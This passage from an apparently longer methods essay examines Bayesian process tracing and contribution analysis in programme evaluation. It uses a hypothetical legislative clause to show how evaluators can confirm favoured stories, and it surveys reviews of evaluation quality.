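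Befani cites the full Uganda evaluation as an example of treating a package of evidence as a single piece. This avoids counting statements that repeat each other as separate evidence, but it gives readers less to check. They can dispute the probability assigned to the package, but cannot easily tell which document or interview it depends on.

Both cases produce a degree of confidence in a claim, not an estimate of how much policy changed. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. A high degree of confidence in such an evaluation therefore usually indicates that someone used the draft, but may not show whether the clause would have existed without it.

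The evaluator Rick Davies took a three-day course in contribution tracing from Befani and Stedman-Bryce. He found it difficult but thought the method was a systematic and transparent way to assess a causal claim. He worried, though, that people without the training would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. He also asked what happens to the claims that evaluators test and find unsupported. If the institute tested ten claims of influence and published only the three that did well, its funders would get too favourable a view of its record, even if all three claims were sound.

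By 2021 evaluators had used the method only a few times. Befani based her guide on six applications, in policy influence, forestry, energy and public health. She says others gave up on the method before overcoming its initial difficulties. She warns commissioners that few evaluators have experience of it, though she does not expect it to cost much more than an ordinary case study.

### Where the probabilities come from

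The 0.04 in the clause example is a guess about how often staff would arrive at an unusual definition without the institute's draft. A doctor can look up how often a blood test comes back positive in people with and without a disease, because researchers have tested many patients and later learned which of them were ill, but nobody has comparable records for clauses in state bills. If the right figure is 0.15, final confidence falls from 0.89 to 0.68. If it is 0.01, final confidence rises to 0.97.

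Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, defend using probabilities in such cases. They treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so it does not require a long series of similar events. They apply this approach to Fairfield's own research on how unequal democracies tax economic elites, replacing the four tests in the original appendix with explicit probabilities. Their argument explains what a probability such as 0.04 means, but it does not show that an evaluator can choose one well.

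Befani replaces single figures with ranges. An evaluator might be "highly confident" that two documents would not share so much text without influence, which Befani translates as a probability of 0.05 to 0.15 that they would. If the prior is 0.5 and influence would produce matching text half the time, the final confidence in influence is between 0.77 and 0.91. For an evaluator who is "reasonably certain", the probability is 0.01 to 0.05 and the final confidence is between 0.91 and 0.98. The ranges show the uncertainty, but choosing between them depends on whether the evaluator feels highly confident or reasonably certain, and few people could distinguish the two precisely.

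She also recommends the formal procedures that other fields use to get probabilities from experts. These differ mainly in how much the experts may talk to each other before they settle on a figure. For the clause, the evaluator could also check similar clauses in bills the institute never worked on. If 2 of 50 contained the institute's definition, 0.04 would have some basis, though a sample that small leaves plenty of room for error.

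The best argument for writing the numbers down is that critics can challenge them one at a time. A sceptic can respond to a figure of 0.04 by producing three other bills with the same wording and asking for a new calculation, but has little to respond to if the evaluator writes only that the copied definition "strongly suggests" influence.

Evaluators also disagree about how strong evidence has to be. Fairfield and Charman proposed measuring its strength in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 30 decibels is a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Befani considers 30 decibels far too strict a standard for good evidence. She compares it with the 95 per cent confidence level common in quantitative social science, which she equates with a ratio of 19. The comparison is loose, because a significance test does not give the probability that a claim is true. But she is surely right that almost no evaluator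 of a policy campaign could honestly claim a ratio of 1,000.

### Rivals that nobody listed

The probability of seeing evidence if a claim is false depends on what happened instead. Suppose the evaluator learns that an insurer's accident form uses the same definition as the institute, and that a lobbyist gave the staff a copy. If the staff did not use the institute's draft, there is perhaps a one in four chance that they worked from the form. The chance of finding the definition in the clause is 0.40 if they did and still 0.04 if they did not. The average is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.13, so the ratio drops from 10 to about 3 and final confidence from 0.89 to 0.71. An evaluator who does not know about the form will report 0.89 and have no reason to doubt it.

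This problem is part of a dispute among political scientists. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, examines advocates' claims for Bayesian process tracing, including that it lets researchers deal fully with rival explanations and prevents confirmation bias. She concludes that in its current state the method in many respects introduces more bias than it corrects, and that the time needed to learn it is another drawback.

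Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, reply with a much more favourable view of the method. Among other issues, they try to clarify what it means for hypotheses to be mutually exclusive, as Bayes' rule requires when a researcher compares several at once. Two causes can operate together, but of the hypotheses "only the first", "only the second" and "both together", only one can be true. For the clause, an evaluator would compare the draft alone, the accident alone, and both together.

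Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, tests this advice on what should be an easy case. Someone has killed a man in Los Angeles. A witness saw Adam's car nearby. Bertrand has a restaurant receipt from another part of the area, timed half an hour before the police found the body, but he had also left the victim a voicemail asking him to come to an office near the scene. Zaks takes three hypotheses from her critics: Adam did it alone, Bertrand did it alone, or Bertrand lured the victim there for Adam to kill. She gives them equal priors and estimates how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. This gives a 92 per cent probability that the two men conspired, although nothing in the evidence connects them to each other.

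Zaks's arithmetic is correct, but much of the 92 per cent comes from assuming at the outset that a conspiracy is no less likely than a lone killer. If the conspiracy starts with a probability of 0.05 and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, the same evidence raises it to only 0.56. The three hypotheses also leave out a killer who is neither Adam nor Bertrand. A defender of the method could fairly call these errors in its use, but Zaks has training in Bayesian statistics, publishes on process tracing and was following the published advice as best she could. Evaluators with a three-day course and a deadline would probably do no better.

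The conspiracy hypothesis did well because it has two culprits and can account for clues that point to either. Contribution claims have the same advantage. The claim that the draft, the sponsor and the accident were all needed fits evidence about any of the three, so an evaluator should give it a lower prior than the vaguer claim that one of them played some part.

Befani avoids part of the difficulty by testing each claim only against its own denial. She does not require the claims to exclude one another, since several organisations may influence the same policy. This suits evaluation well, but a denial such as "the staff did not use the draft" still covers any causes that have not been listed.

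### Numbers chosen to please

Evaluators who want a claim to be true can get that answer by choosing suitable probabilities. Befani describes several ways this happens without dishonesty. An evaluator may investigate the institute's contacts with the staff more thoroughly than anyone else's, forget a rival draft, or treat a friendly witness as a smoking gun. All three make the evidence seem less likely under rival explanations than it was. The evaluator may also underestimate how likely a hoop test's evidence would be if the claim were true, so that failing to find it barely lowers confidence in the claim.

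She concludes that when the people paying for an evaluation want a claim confirmed, reviewers should trust high probabilities more than low ones. In the clause example, they should check the 0.04 rather than the 0.95.

How much a match should count depends on how the evaluator searched for it. Suppose they compared 25 phrases from the draft with the final clause, and each had a 4 per cent chance of matching by coincidence. The chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64 per cent, even if the staff had never opened the draft. The likelihood ratio for finding at least one match could then be no more than 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6, rather than 10. The ratio of 10 applies only if the evaluator specified the phrase before looking.

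Evaluators can apply the same discipline to the rest of the evidence by writing down their tests and probabilities before they open the files. Befani advises them to look as hard for evidence that would disprove a claim as for evidence that would confirm it, and to be suspicious of any set of evidence that is entirely favourable. The claim must also be precise enough to be proved wrong. One example is "the staff used the institute's draft to write the definition of a serious accident".

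Befani and Stedman-Bryce claim that contribution tracing reduces confirmation bias. This is plausible, but they designed the method and taught courses in it, and a demonstration on one campaign cannot establish the claim. A proper test would compare evaluators who use the method with evaluators who do not, with both groups working from the same files on cases where someone else knows the answer.

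### Verdicts without numbers

For evaluators who do not want to assign probabilities, Befani offers a scale that needs only the names of the tests. The scale builds on earlier work for the British government's energy department and assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

| What the evaluator found | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least one smoking gun, and no failed hoop test | Strong support for the claim |
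| Passed hoop tests, but no smoking gun | Possible support for the claim |
| A smoking gun and a failed hoop test | Contradiction |
| No smoking gun despite a search, and no hoop tests tried | Possible support for the opposite |
| A failed hoop test, and no smoking gun despite a search | Strong support for the opposite |

The scale is easy to explain to a funder, but Befani shows that it hides large differences between cases where the evidence conflicts. Two of her examples count as contradictions on the scale. In one, a smoking gun and a failed hoop test cancel out and leave confidence in the claim at 0.5, where it began. In the other, with slightly different probabilities, the same combination lowers confidence to 0.13, which is a fairly convincing rejection of the claim.

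The same conflict could arise if the clause copied the institute's definition but the files contained no record that the staff had received the draft. The ratios would be 10 and 0.1, which cancel out, so confidence would stay at 0.30. The evaluator should then leave the numbers unchanged and find out how the definition reached the staff, perhaps by asking whether a coalition member had passed it on.

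## Contribution analysis step by step, and whether it tests rival explanations

Process tracing helps an evaluator judge each piece of evidence about the clause, but the evaluator also needs a plan for what evidence to collect and when to stop. John Mayne's contribution analysis provides one. It produces an account of how the intervention contributed, which Mayne called the contribution story. The main worry about the method is that an evaluator who sets out to build such a story will nearly always succeed.

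### From performance reports to causal claims

Mayne sketched nine elements of contribution analysis in a 1999 discussion paper for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, when he still saw the method as a way to use existing performance data. Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire recount in *Contribution Analysis Applied* (2011) that he condensed these into six steps in 2001 and wrote that the analysis should present "the best case possible" for attribution with the available evidence.

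He may only have meant that officials should make the most of limited data. Even so, a department reporting on its own work can reasonably try to make the best case, since readers know who wrote the report, but that aim is risky for an evaluator who has to find out whether the programme worked.

Mayne presented the six steps as an approach to evaluation in 2008, and in 2011 he recommended them for complex programmes where no counterfactual comparison was possible. Dybdal and colleagues found that he had changed the steps only slightly, but the conclusions he drew from them had become much stronger. An evaluator could claim a "plausible association" between a programme and a result in 2001, and by 2011 could infer, with reasonable confidence, that the programme had helped to cause the result.

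### What happens at each step

| Step | What the evaluator starts with | What the evaluator has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the cause-and-effect question | A request such as "Did the campaign work?" | A question that evidence can answer, and a list of other likely influences |
| 2. Develop a theory of change | The question, staff accounts and earlier research | A chain of links, with the assumptions and risks behind each |
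| 3. Gather the existing evidence | The theory, and whatever records and studies exist | Evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences |
| 4. Assemble the contribution story and assess the challenges to it | The existing evidence | A first version of the story, and a list of its weak points |
| 5. Seek out additional evidence | The list of weak points | New evidence about them, from interviews, surveys or case studies |
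| 6. Revise and strengthen the story | The first version and the new evidence | A more credible story, or a reason to return to step 4 |

In step 1, the evaluator may have to persuade a funder to change its original question. According to *Tools and Tips* (2021), from the British evaluation consultancy Itad, contribution analysis suits questions about the roles different actors played, but not questions about return on investment or attribution. The evaluator also asks whether the intervention was big enough to matter. If the institute had sent only one email in 18 months, an important contribution would hardly be plausible, and Mayne would have reconsidered whether to study causes at all.

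For step 2, Mayne distinguished what a programme controls from what it influences directly or indirectly. The institute controls whether it sends the briefing, directly influences the people who read it, and only indirectly influences the final vote. If the people involved disagree about how the campaign worked, the evaluator may need to test each theory at the links where the theories differ.

Until the end of step 4, the evaluator relies on existing evidence, conversations with programme staff and perhaps some experts. Step 4 therefore determines how the evaluator spends the rest of the budget. Ton considers it the key to the whole design. He directs new research at "causal hotspots", the parts of the theory that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider would most likely challenge. In the clause theory, one hotspot is the link from believing that accident reports arrive too late to proposing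 an amendment. Ton has also added a step at the start, to take account of different viewpoints, and one at the end, to make the findings useful to the people who need them.

### When an evaluator may claim a contribution

In 2008 Mayne gave four conditions for inferring that a programme had contributed to a result:

1. The programme has a reasoned theory of change, with plausible assumptions that at least some of the main people involved accept.
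2. Staff carried out the planned activities.
3. The expected chain of results occurred.
4. The evaluator assessed the other influences, and either showed that they made no significant contribution or recognised the contribution they made.

An evaluator of the clause can meet the condition about other influences whatever they find out about the accident, either by saying that it mattered little or by giving it credit if it mattered a great deal. They do not have to ask whether the accident would have been enough without the institute.

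Mayne's 2011 version was stricter. It had five criteria, and the evaluator had to disprove alternative explanations as well as take other influences into account. The evaluator could no longer just mention the staff draft, but would have to show that the clause did not come from it.

Mayne also distinguished three levels of analysis. In a minimalist analysis, the evaluator develops the theory and confirms that staff delivered what they promised. His example was a vaccination programme, where counting vaccinations is enough because earlier programmes have shown that vaccinated people become immune. At the next level, the evaluator also checks the results that the programme influences directly, such as whether legislators changed their minds. At the most demanding level, the evaluator also checks later outcomes, such as the legislative vote.

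A minimalist analysis of the clause would establish only that the institute had a plausible theory and had sent its briefings. Nobody has shown that briefings change laws as reliably as vaccines produce immunity, so a funder should not accept a contribution claim on that basis.

### Tools for comparing explanations

Lemire, Nielsen and Dybdal introduced the Relevant Explanation Finder in 2012 to help evaluators deal with rival explanations. According to *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019), the evaluator starts at the design stage by listing competing mechanisms, which are other processes that could have produced the result, and influencing factors, which are conditions that help or hinder a mechanism. The evaluator then plans how to find out how much each one mattered.

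The accident could be a competing mechanism, if it frightened legislators into writing their own clause, or an influencing factor, if it made them pay attention to the institute's briefing. An evaluator who lists it only as an influencing factor has already assumed that the institute's work mattered. The accident should therefore appear in the inventory twice, with different traces for each role.

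Nielsen and Lemire report that Biggs and colleagues used a modified version of the tool on a public health programme in primary schools. They found it useful but thought its criteria should be simpler.

Even with an inventory, evaluators can handle rival explanations badly. Ton and colleagues list common problems, including considering too many or too few rival explanations, assessing each one superficially, and struggling to fit the results into the final report. Evaluators often can't spend as much time on each rival explanation as on the programme they were hired to study. Some rival explanations also emerge only during the programme, so evaluators can't list them at the start.

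Delahais and Toulemonde rule out some rival explanations simply by checking dates. Others may be too closely tied to the programme to separate from it. CDC, the British government's development finance institution, tries to draw private investment into developing countries, where another British programme may be improving conditions for investors. Ton and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to evaluate two such programmes together than to treat one as a rival to the other. The same might apply to the institute and the coalition if they had planned every meeting together.

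Delahais and Toulemonde also proposed evidence analysis tables. For each link in the theory, the evaluator records every source, whether it confirms or refutes the link, and how strong its evidence is. Readers can then see evidence against the programme that an evaluator might leave out of a narrative.

The table doesn't determine how much the contrary evidence should count. Nielsen and Lemire print a template with three invented entries. Two confirm the programme's intended effect and are rated "strong" and "medium". The only refuting entry, an interview with one person, is rated "weak". The template is an illustration, but an evaluator of the clause could produce the same pattern by interviewing four of the institute's allies and one opponent, and discounting the opponent's evidence because only one person gave it.

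### Scores for the size of a contribution

Evaluators produce the contribution scores that Ton and Mayne worked on by asking people affected by a programme how much something changed and how much the programme influenced the change. The score reflects both answers, so a firm whose profits doubled for reasons unrelated to the programme should receive a low score.

Ton and colleagues describe how evaluators used these scores on the Private Enterprise Programme Ethiopia, which, among other things, supported companies that supplied services to other firms. A survey showed that profits grew faster on average at firms that used the improved services. The evaluators compared supported with unsupported firms, controlling for factors such as location and type of product, and estimated a range for the change in profits associated with support. They then made a second estimate from the contribution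 scores of supported firms alone to check and narrow the range.

Case studies showed that the programme had improved performance in only some sectors. The evaluators therefore assumed higher efficiency only in those sectors when they used a model of the Ethiopian economy to make low and high estimates of the jobs created. These estimates are much more informative than a statement that the programme contributed. But the evaluators could not rule out that the programme had chosen firms that would have done better anyway. The scores also depend on people's own judgement of what helped them, which can be mistaken. The Ghanaian stove users reported benefits from cleaner air, although the air they breathed was no cleaner.

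An evaluator could ask committee members to score the institute, the accident and the coalition, but with only one bill the result would be little more than a ranking of opinions. Mayne accepted perceived influence as one way to interpret importance, along with the role each cause played, the money spent on it, and the size of the obstacles to change. The institute might rank first on spending and last on perceived influence, so evaluators who rank causes should say which measure they used.

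### Sixty-five French evaluations

Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère (2019) used contribution analysis to assess whether 65 evaluations in France had contributed to the modernisation of public action. They borrowed from process tracing and identified ten empirical tests to increase confidence in claims that an intervention had an impact, according to Nielsen and Lemire. They also measured how confident they were in each contribution.

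With 65 cases, evaluators can apply the same tests to each one and see which do badly. They can also usefully compare an evaluation that officials ignored with one they acted on. Someone studying the clause has no such comparison but could still use a standard set of tests, which makes it harder to choose only tests that the institute will pass.

A test can increase confidence in a claim only if failing it would reduce that confidence. Suppose an evaluator gives a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. The claim has an 80 per cent chance of passing a test if it is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. Passing raises the claim's probability to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 67 per cent, and failing lowers it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25 per cent. The claim has a 60 per cent chance of passing overall, so the weighted average of the two results is 0.60 × 67 + 0.40 × 25 = 50 per cent, the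 same as the starting probability.

Evaluators therefore cannot expect a fair test to make them more confident on average. Yet Befani and Mayne, quoted by Ton and colleagues, describe contribution analysis as logical steps, each "increasing our confidence that the intervention had an impact". If every step is certain to increase confidence, the steps do not test whether the intervention had an impact.

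### The charge that evaluators only confirm a story

Doubts about contribution analysis can be combined into one argument:

1. The evaluator looks mainly for events that the programme's own theory predicts.
2. The programme's staff supply much of the evidence.
3. When the evidence does not fit, the evaluator revises the story.
4. No step requires the evaluator to state what would defeat the story.
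5. The evaluator will therefore probably find a contribution whether or not there was one.

Mayne's instructions support the claim that evaluators look mainly for evidence about the programme's own theory. In 2008 he thought it unrealistic to do original research on outside influences, and advised evaluators to gather the information and opinions already available. An evaluator might then conduct twenty new interviews about the institute's briefing but only search newspapers for evidence about the coalition. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* he still gave outside causes a limited role.

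Staff know the programme best, so they are also an important source, especially before step 5. But they also know which documents make it look good. Mayne suggested asking stakeholders in step 4 whether they agreed that the programme had made an important contribution "or not". This wording allows a negative answer, but people whose jobs depend on the programme are unlikely to give one.

Revising the theory is acceptable as long as the evaluator tests the new version on fresh evidence. Mayne expected new evidence to make the story more credible, by supporting its weaker parts or suggesting changes to the theory. He did not discuss evidence that would make the evaluator abandon it.

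Evidence can defeat a contribution story, so the complaint that nothing could is too strong. If nobody read the institute's briefing, for example, the expected chain of results did not occur, and the claim fails one of Mayne's four conditions. But the evaluator can avoid this failure in step 6 by replacing the briefing with the institute's testimony at a hearing. This freedom to revise the story makes the conditions much easier to meet.

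How much this matters depends on how often evaluators report a contribution when there was none. Nobody knows the real rates, so the figures here are invented. Suppose evaluators report a contribution in 95 per cent of cases where there was one and 80 per cent of cases where there was not. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. A funder who gave the institute a 30 per cent chance of having contributed should raise it to only 34 per cent after reading the report.

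### What the method's reviewers found

Vaessen and Raimondo applied contribution analysis to prizes awarded by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. According to Nielsen and Lemire, they concluded that the method had not matured into a rigorous way to evaluate impact and needed further grounds for causal claims. Vaessen and Raimondo's paper appeared in 2012 in a special issue edited by Mayne himself.

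Budhwani and McDavid (2017), in *Contribution Analysis*, reviewed the literature and found methodological problems in how evaluators applied the approach. They still considered it useful and suggested ways to make it more rigorous. Nielsen and Lemire add that the two wanted to strengthen causal claims, among other areas. McDavid later suggested that the method had become so popular that some evaluations were contribution analysis only in name.

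These criticisms show that evaluators had weak grounds for some causal claims, but the claims may still be true. The method's defenders could use McDavid's remark to blame poor results on evaluators who did not follow the method. They would then need to show that evaluators who do follow it get better answers.

Nielsen and Lemire's own review covers 53 publications, 20 by Mayne and 33 by other authors. To select the 33, they searched ten evaluation journals for articles published between 2001 and 2023, found 202, and kept those that explicitly applied or discussed contribution analysis. Most of the evaluators who applied it called it useful or appropriate, but people who choose a method and publish an article about it probably liked it to begin with.

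Nielsen and Lemire's review traces how the method developed but does not count how many evaluators rejected a contribution claim. That count would be much better evidence on whether contribution analysis is a real test. They acknowledge that they left out many applications in other journals and in unpublished reports. A separate 2024 scoping review covers health evaluations.

### How Mayne and other practitioners reply

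In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, Mayne argued that evaluators can avoid bias with a robust theory of change, and that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to a contribution claim. According to Nielsen and Lemire, Mayne vehemently rejected the criticism that evaluators base the theory solely on what stakeholders think.

A robust theory helps because, if each assumption is necessary and measurable, it makes more predictions that could prove wrong. For example, if the sponsor must have had the draft before writing the clause, an evaluator can check the dates. But a plausible and detailed theory of the institute's campaign doesn't cover what the coalition was doing. Ignoring the institute's opinion of itself is also not enough if the institute chose which emails to hand over.

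In *Applying contribution analysis* (2012), Delahais and Toulemonde drew on five evaluations of EU policies in areas such as agriculture and employment. They defended the six steps as structured and traceable, so that a reader can follow how the evaluator reached a conclusion. In a later evaluation of whether research had contributed to sustainable forest management, they proposed having experts review the contribution story.

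Traceable reasoning lets a sceptic find the point where an evaluator treated the briefing as testimony. An outside expert may also know of a rival explanation that the evaluator missed. But both checks happen after the evaluator has built the contribution story, and a reviewer who sees only the evidence collected for that story may not realise what is missing.

Itad's *CDC Brief contribution analysis and Bayesian Updating* (2019) states that contribution analysis can provide evidence that an intervention did or did not make a difference, and suggests adding Bayesian updating. INTRAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2017) sets a lower standard, a narrative that a reasonable person would be likely to accept, but reasonable people often accept a false narrative if they haven't been shown a better one.

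### The clause, with evidence gathered to confirm

Suppose the institute did less than it believes, and the sponsor's office had already written a clause with a 72-hour deadline in month seven, after a worker in her district complained about slow reports. When the institute's draft arrived in month eight, the office liked its definition of a serious accident and copied it into the existing clause. The accident in month nine then brought the votes.

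An evaluator who does not know this first asks whether the institute contributed to the clause. The evaluator then writes the five-link theory with the institute's staff, who provide the briefing, a list of meetings and a grateful letter from the sponsor. The final bill contains the copied definition. In step 4, the evaluator decides that the weakest link is whether the briefing persuaded anyone.

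For step 5, the institute suggests six people to interview. Four praise its work, but the sponsor's aide says the sponsor never read the briefing but did hear the institute's witness at a hearing. The evaluator revises the theory, replacing the briefing with the testimony as what persuaded the sponsor. In the report, the evaluator acknowledges that the accident helped and concludes that the institute made an important contribution to the 72-hour clause.

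The evaluator has completed all six steps and can make a case that the campaign meets the four conditions Mayne set out in 2008. Everything the interviewees said may be true, but nobody asked them whether the clause existed before the institute's draft arrived, because neither version of the theory included that possibility.

### The clause, with defeating evidence fixed in advance

A second evaluator studies the same events but writes two claims in step 1, a strong one about whether the clause would exist and a weaker one about its wording. In step 2 they also write short theories for the staff, the coalition, the accident and the sponsor's own initiative. Before opening any files, they decide what would count against each claim.

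| Claim | What would defeat it | Where the evaluator will look |
|---|---|---|
| Without the institute, this legislature would not have passed a 72-hour clause | A clause with that deadline, written before the institute's draft arrived and without its help | Every saved version in the sponsor's office and the committee's files |
| The institute's draft supplied the definition of a serious accident | The same definition in an earlier version, or in another document that the office was using | The same files, laws in other states, and papers from other lobbyists |

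The evaluator asks the sponsor's office for its saved versions and interviews two lobbyists who opposed the bill. The month-seven version has the 72-hour deadline but a different definition. The aide explains the worker's complaint, and a dated letter supports her account. The first claim therefore fails, but the second survives because the new definition appears four days after the draft arrived and the evaluator finds it nowhere else.

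The institute may object that its briefing in month three gave the sponsor the idea for the deadline. That could be true, but it is a new claim, and the evaluator should report it as untested until they have looked for evidence that could refute it. An email from month four in which the sponsor called the briefing a waste of time would be strong evidence against the claim.

The funder learns that its money probably changed which accidents operators must report, but not the requirement to report them within 72 hours. That may still be a valuable result if the new definition covers many more accidents. The first evaluator's report would have misled the funder about what its money had achieved.

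Fixing the tests in advance has drawbacks. The sponsor may refuse to share her files, and the evaluator would then have to leave the first claim unresolved. A strict evaluator will also miss some real contributions that left few traces. Suppose strict evaluators confirm 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. They miss more successes than evaluators who confirm 95 per cent of true claims, but their favourable reports have a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the funder's estimate of the probability that a claim is true from 30 to 63 per cent.

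Mayne's six steps allow evaluators to test rival explanations but do not require it. The charge is therefore fair only as a criticism of what the steps require. A funder who wants rival explanations tested has to ask for this when it commissions the work.

### New standards for the method

In a review copyrighted 2026, Nielsen and Lemire propose tentative quality standards modelled on those for realist evaluation. Evaluators would have to identify the most important alternative explanations, justify their choice of which links to test, and test hypotheses about the links and the alternatives systematically and transparently. An evaluator who never looked for an earlier version of the clause would have trouble meeting these standards.

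None of the standards requires evaluators to decide, before they see the results, what evidence would lead them to reject the theory of change. One standard requires them to refine the theory based on the analysis. This makes sense if the theory is partly right, but evaluators also need to know when to abandon it. Nielsen and Lemire say that leading practitioners would have to work out the details together.

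The World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (Ton, Delahais and colleagues, 2026) came out in March 2026, after workshops with experienced practitioners in 2025. It is written for evaluators who already know the method, and it divides the six steps into theory building and theory testing.

The World Bank recommends that evaluators first work out how the change happened and then how the intervention contributed to it. This order is better for testing rival explanations. An evaluator who began with the history of the clause would probably ask for its earliest version before asking about the institute.

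But the Bank also says that evaluators should move back and forth between evidence, theory and alternative explanations until the theory becomes an "explanation of change", rather than treat the initial theory as a hypothesis to test. The Bank wants people involved in the intervention to help refine the contribution claims. Evaluators may learn a great deal this way, but unless they also test the final explanation on new evidence, they risk making the same mistake as the first evaluator of the clause.

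The Bank's evaluation group has practical reasons to want clearer standards. An internal assessment found that its evaluators underused contribution analysis or used it inconsistently. The Bank also plans to use the method for the "Results Narratives" it introduced with its 2023 scorecard, which returns the method to its original purpose of performance reporting. White and Phillips found that the Bank typically dated a country's reforms from its own first loan. An evaluator could guard against that mistake by deciding in advance to reject the claim that the Bank started a reform if the reform was already under way before the loan.

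## What reviews have found about the quality of these evaluations

An evaluator could meet every standard that Nielsen and Lemire propose and still be wrong about the clause. Reviewers who judge the quality of evaluations, a practice called meta-evaluation, therefore have to ask whether the evaluators did what their method requires, whether a second team would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, and whether the conclusion is true. They can often answer the first question by reading reports. They need at least two teams to answer the second, and they need to know the right answer from another source to answer the third.

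### Whether evaluators follow the method they name

Coryn and colleagues reviewed 45 theory-driven evaluations from 1990 to 2009. They also drew up five principles from what leading writers said such evaluations should do, which Carter (2012), in *Theory-based evaluation approach*, lists in a rapid review for DFID. Evaluators should:

- formulate a plausible theory of the programme;
- build their questions around it;
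- use it to plan and carry out the evaluation;
- measure the things it mentions;
- look for breakdowns and side effects, judge whether the programme worked, and explain what caused what.

None of the five explicitly tells evaluators to rule out rival explanations, though they could hardly satisfy the last one otherwise.

Sheringham, Solmi and colleagues (2017) report in *The value of theory in programmes to implement clinical guidelines* that in many apparently theory-driven evaluations, the theory did not visibly shape the questions, methods or interpretation. An evaluator of the clause would make this mistake by including the five-link theory in the report but choosing interviewees by their availability rather than by what they could reveal about the links.

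Reviewers can measure how well evaluators follow a method only if people agree on what the method is. Carter found that experts disagreed about whether such agreement exists. Coryn and colleagues saw little consensus on the central features of theory-based evaluation, while another expert told Carter that the basic concept was "completely consistent" and only the language differed. Both may be right, since people can agree that evaluators should test a theory but disagree about what counts as a test.

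In a larger review of 131 published theory-based evaluations, which Lemire summarised on the American Evaluation Association's blog, he and three colleagues looked at where the theories came from. In 43 per cent, evaluators combined sources such as stakeholders, earlier research and programme documents. Another 18 per cent relied only on earlier research and 12 per cent only on stakeholders. In 19 per cent, evaluators did not specify the source, so a reader cannot tell whether the theory came from the programme's designers or from an evaluator who already knew the results.

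The review also measured how often theories of change contain no theory, which was the 3ie economist's complaint. Sixty per cent of the evaluations made no explicit use of social science, another 17 per cent mentioned a social science theory without showing how they had used it, and only 23 per cent built the programme's theory on one. A theory that comes entirely from staff may still be correct, but it has been tested less before the evaluation begins.

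Reviews of realist evaluations have been particularly harsh. According to *Protocol—the RAMESES II study*, the plan for the project that produced the realist reporting standards, two publications had shown that many so-called realist evaluations misapplied the concepts and produced misleading findings as a result. In one of them, Pawson and Manzano-Santaella used flawed evaluations to illustrate three common errors. Some evaluators reported that two things went together without explaining why. Others relied on qualitative data alone, or compiled overlong lists of contexts, mechanisms and outcomes. Because these examples were chosen for their flaws, they don't show how often the errors occur. A finding based on bad reasoning may still be true, so "unsupported" would be a safer word than "misleading".

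Reliance on qualitative data seems to be widespread. In *Methods in realist evaluation*, Renmans and Pleguezuelo (2023) found that evaluators mostly use interviews and often have no theoretical reason for their choice of methods or sample. In *Nothing as practical as an analytical strategy in realist evaluation*, Nielsen and Lemire draw on a comprehensive review to recommend how realist evaluators should analyse their data.

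Readers need to see that analysis to judge a revised theory, but Malengreaux and colleagues found that health promotion evaluations reported little of it. Of the 11 evaluations that revised a theory, three did not include the original in the article. Only one of the 11 gave a reason for each change, and it was one of the three that left out the original, so its readers could not compare the two versions.

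There is less evidence on contribution analysis. In *The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions* (2024), Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched 15 databases for peer-reviewed articles from 1999 to 2023. *Evaluating Complex Health Interventions through Contribution Analysis*, a 2026 abstract of the same review, reports that the search returned 1,875 citations. Only seven studies, on subjects such as nutrition, substance misuse and suicide prevention, remained after screening. Most evaluators used Mayne's six steps, often adapting them to the setting.

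The seven studies found the method flexible and useful to decision-makers, but they also reported difficulty in deciding how much evidence a contribution claim needs and in finding the time and data for several rounds of collection. The first difficulty is more serious, because an evaluator who does not know how much evidence is enough can follow all six steps and stop as soon as the findings look favourable. Buetti and colleagues recommend reporting guidelines, more standard methods and stronger engagement with stakeholders. Stakeholders can correct an evaluator's misunderstandings, but if they are mostly programme staff, more engagement may also worsen the bias that White and Phillips describe.

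Limited budgets explain some departures from the method. Nielsen and Lemire mention a team led by Downes that merged the first steps of contribution analysis and narrowed its questions to save resources. This doesn't have to make the findings worse, as long as the evaluators say which links they left out.

All these reviews look mainly at journal articles, while many evaluations are written as reports for the people who paid for them. The articles may be better than average, because editors reject weak work. They may also make the methods look more successful than they are, if evaluators are less likely to write up a failure. Coryn and colleagues asked for more published examples, including failures. Some of the gaps in the articles may come from word limits, since evaluators may have put the original theory in a longer report.

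### Whether a second evaluator would agree

A review of reports on different programmes cannot show whether two evaluators would reach the same conclusion about one programme. Befani treats this as reliability, meaning how stable findings are when someone repeats the data collection and analysis. She considers qualitative methods weak on reliability. Evaluators have textbooks on how to write theories and run interviews, but she sees no recognised standard for using the interviews to judge the theory.

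Two evaluators of the clause might write different theories, interview different aides, or disagree about how much the copied definition should count. Befani describes another source of disagreement called conservatism. Psychologists have shown in several experiments that people who see new evidence change their minds in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule requires.

Suppose one evaluator starts with a probability of 0.20 that the staff used the institute's draft, and another starts with 0.60. Both find the same evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 9. If they apply the full ratio, they end at 0.69 and 0.93, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24. If they both make the same error and treat the ratio as 3, they end at 0.43 and 0.82, and the gap shrinks only to 39 points.

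Befani argues that using Bayes' formula eliminates conservatism completely, but it does so only if evaluators enter the right ratio. Someone who undervalues the evidence may well enter a ratio of 3, and the calculation will not correct that.

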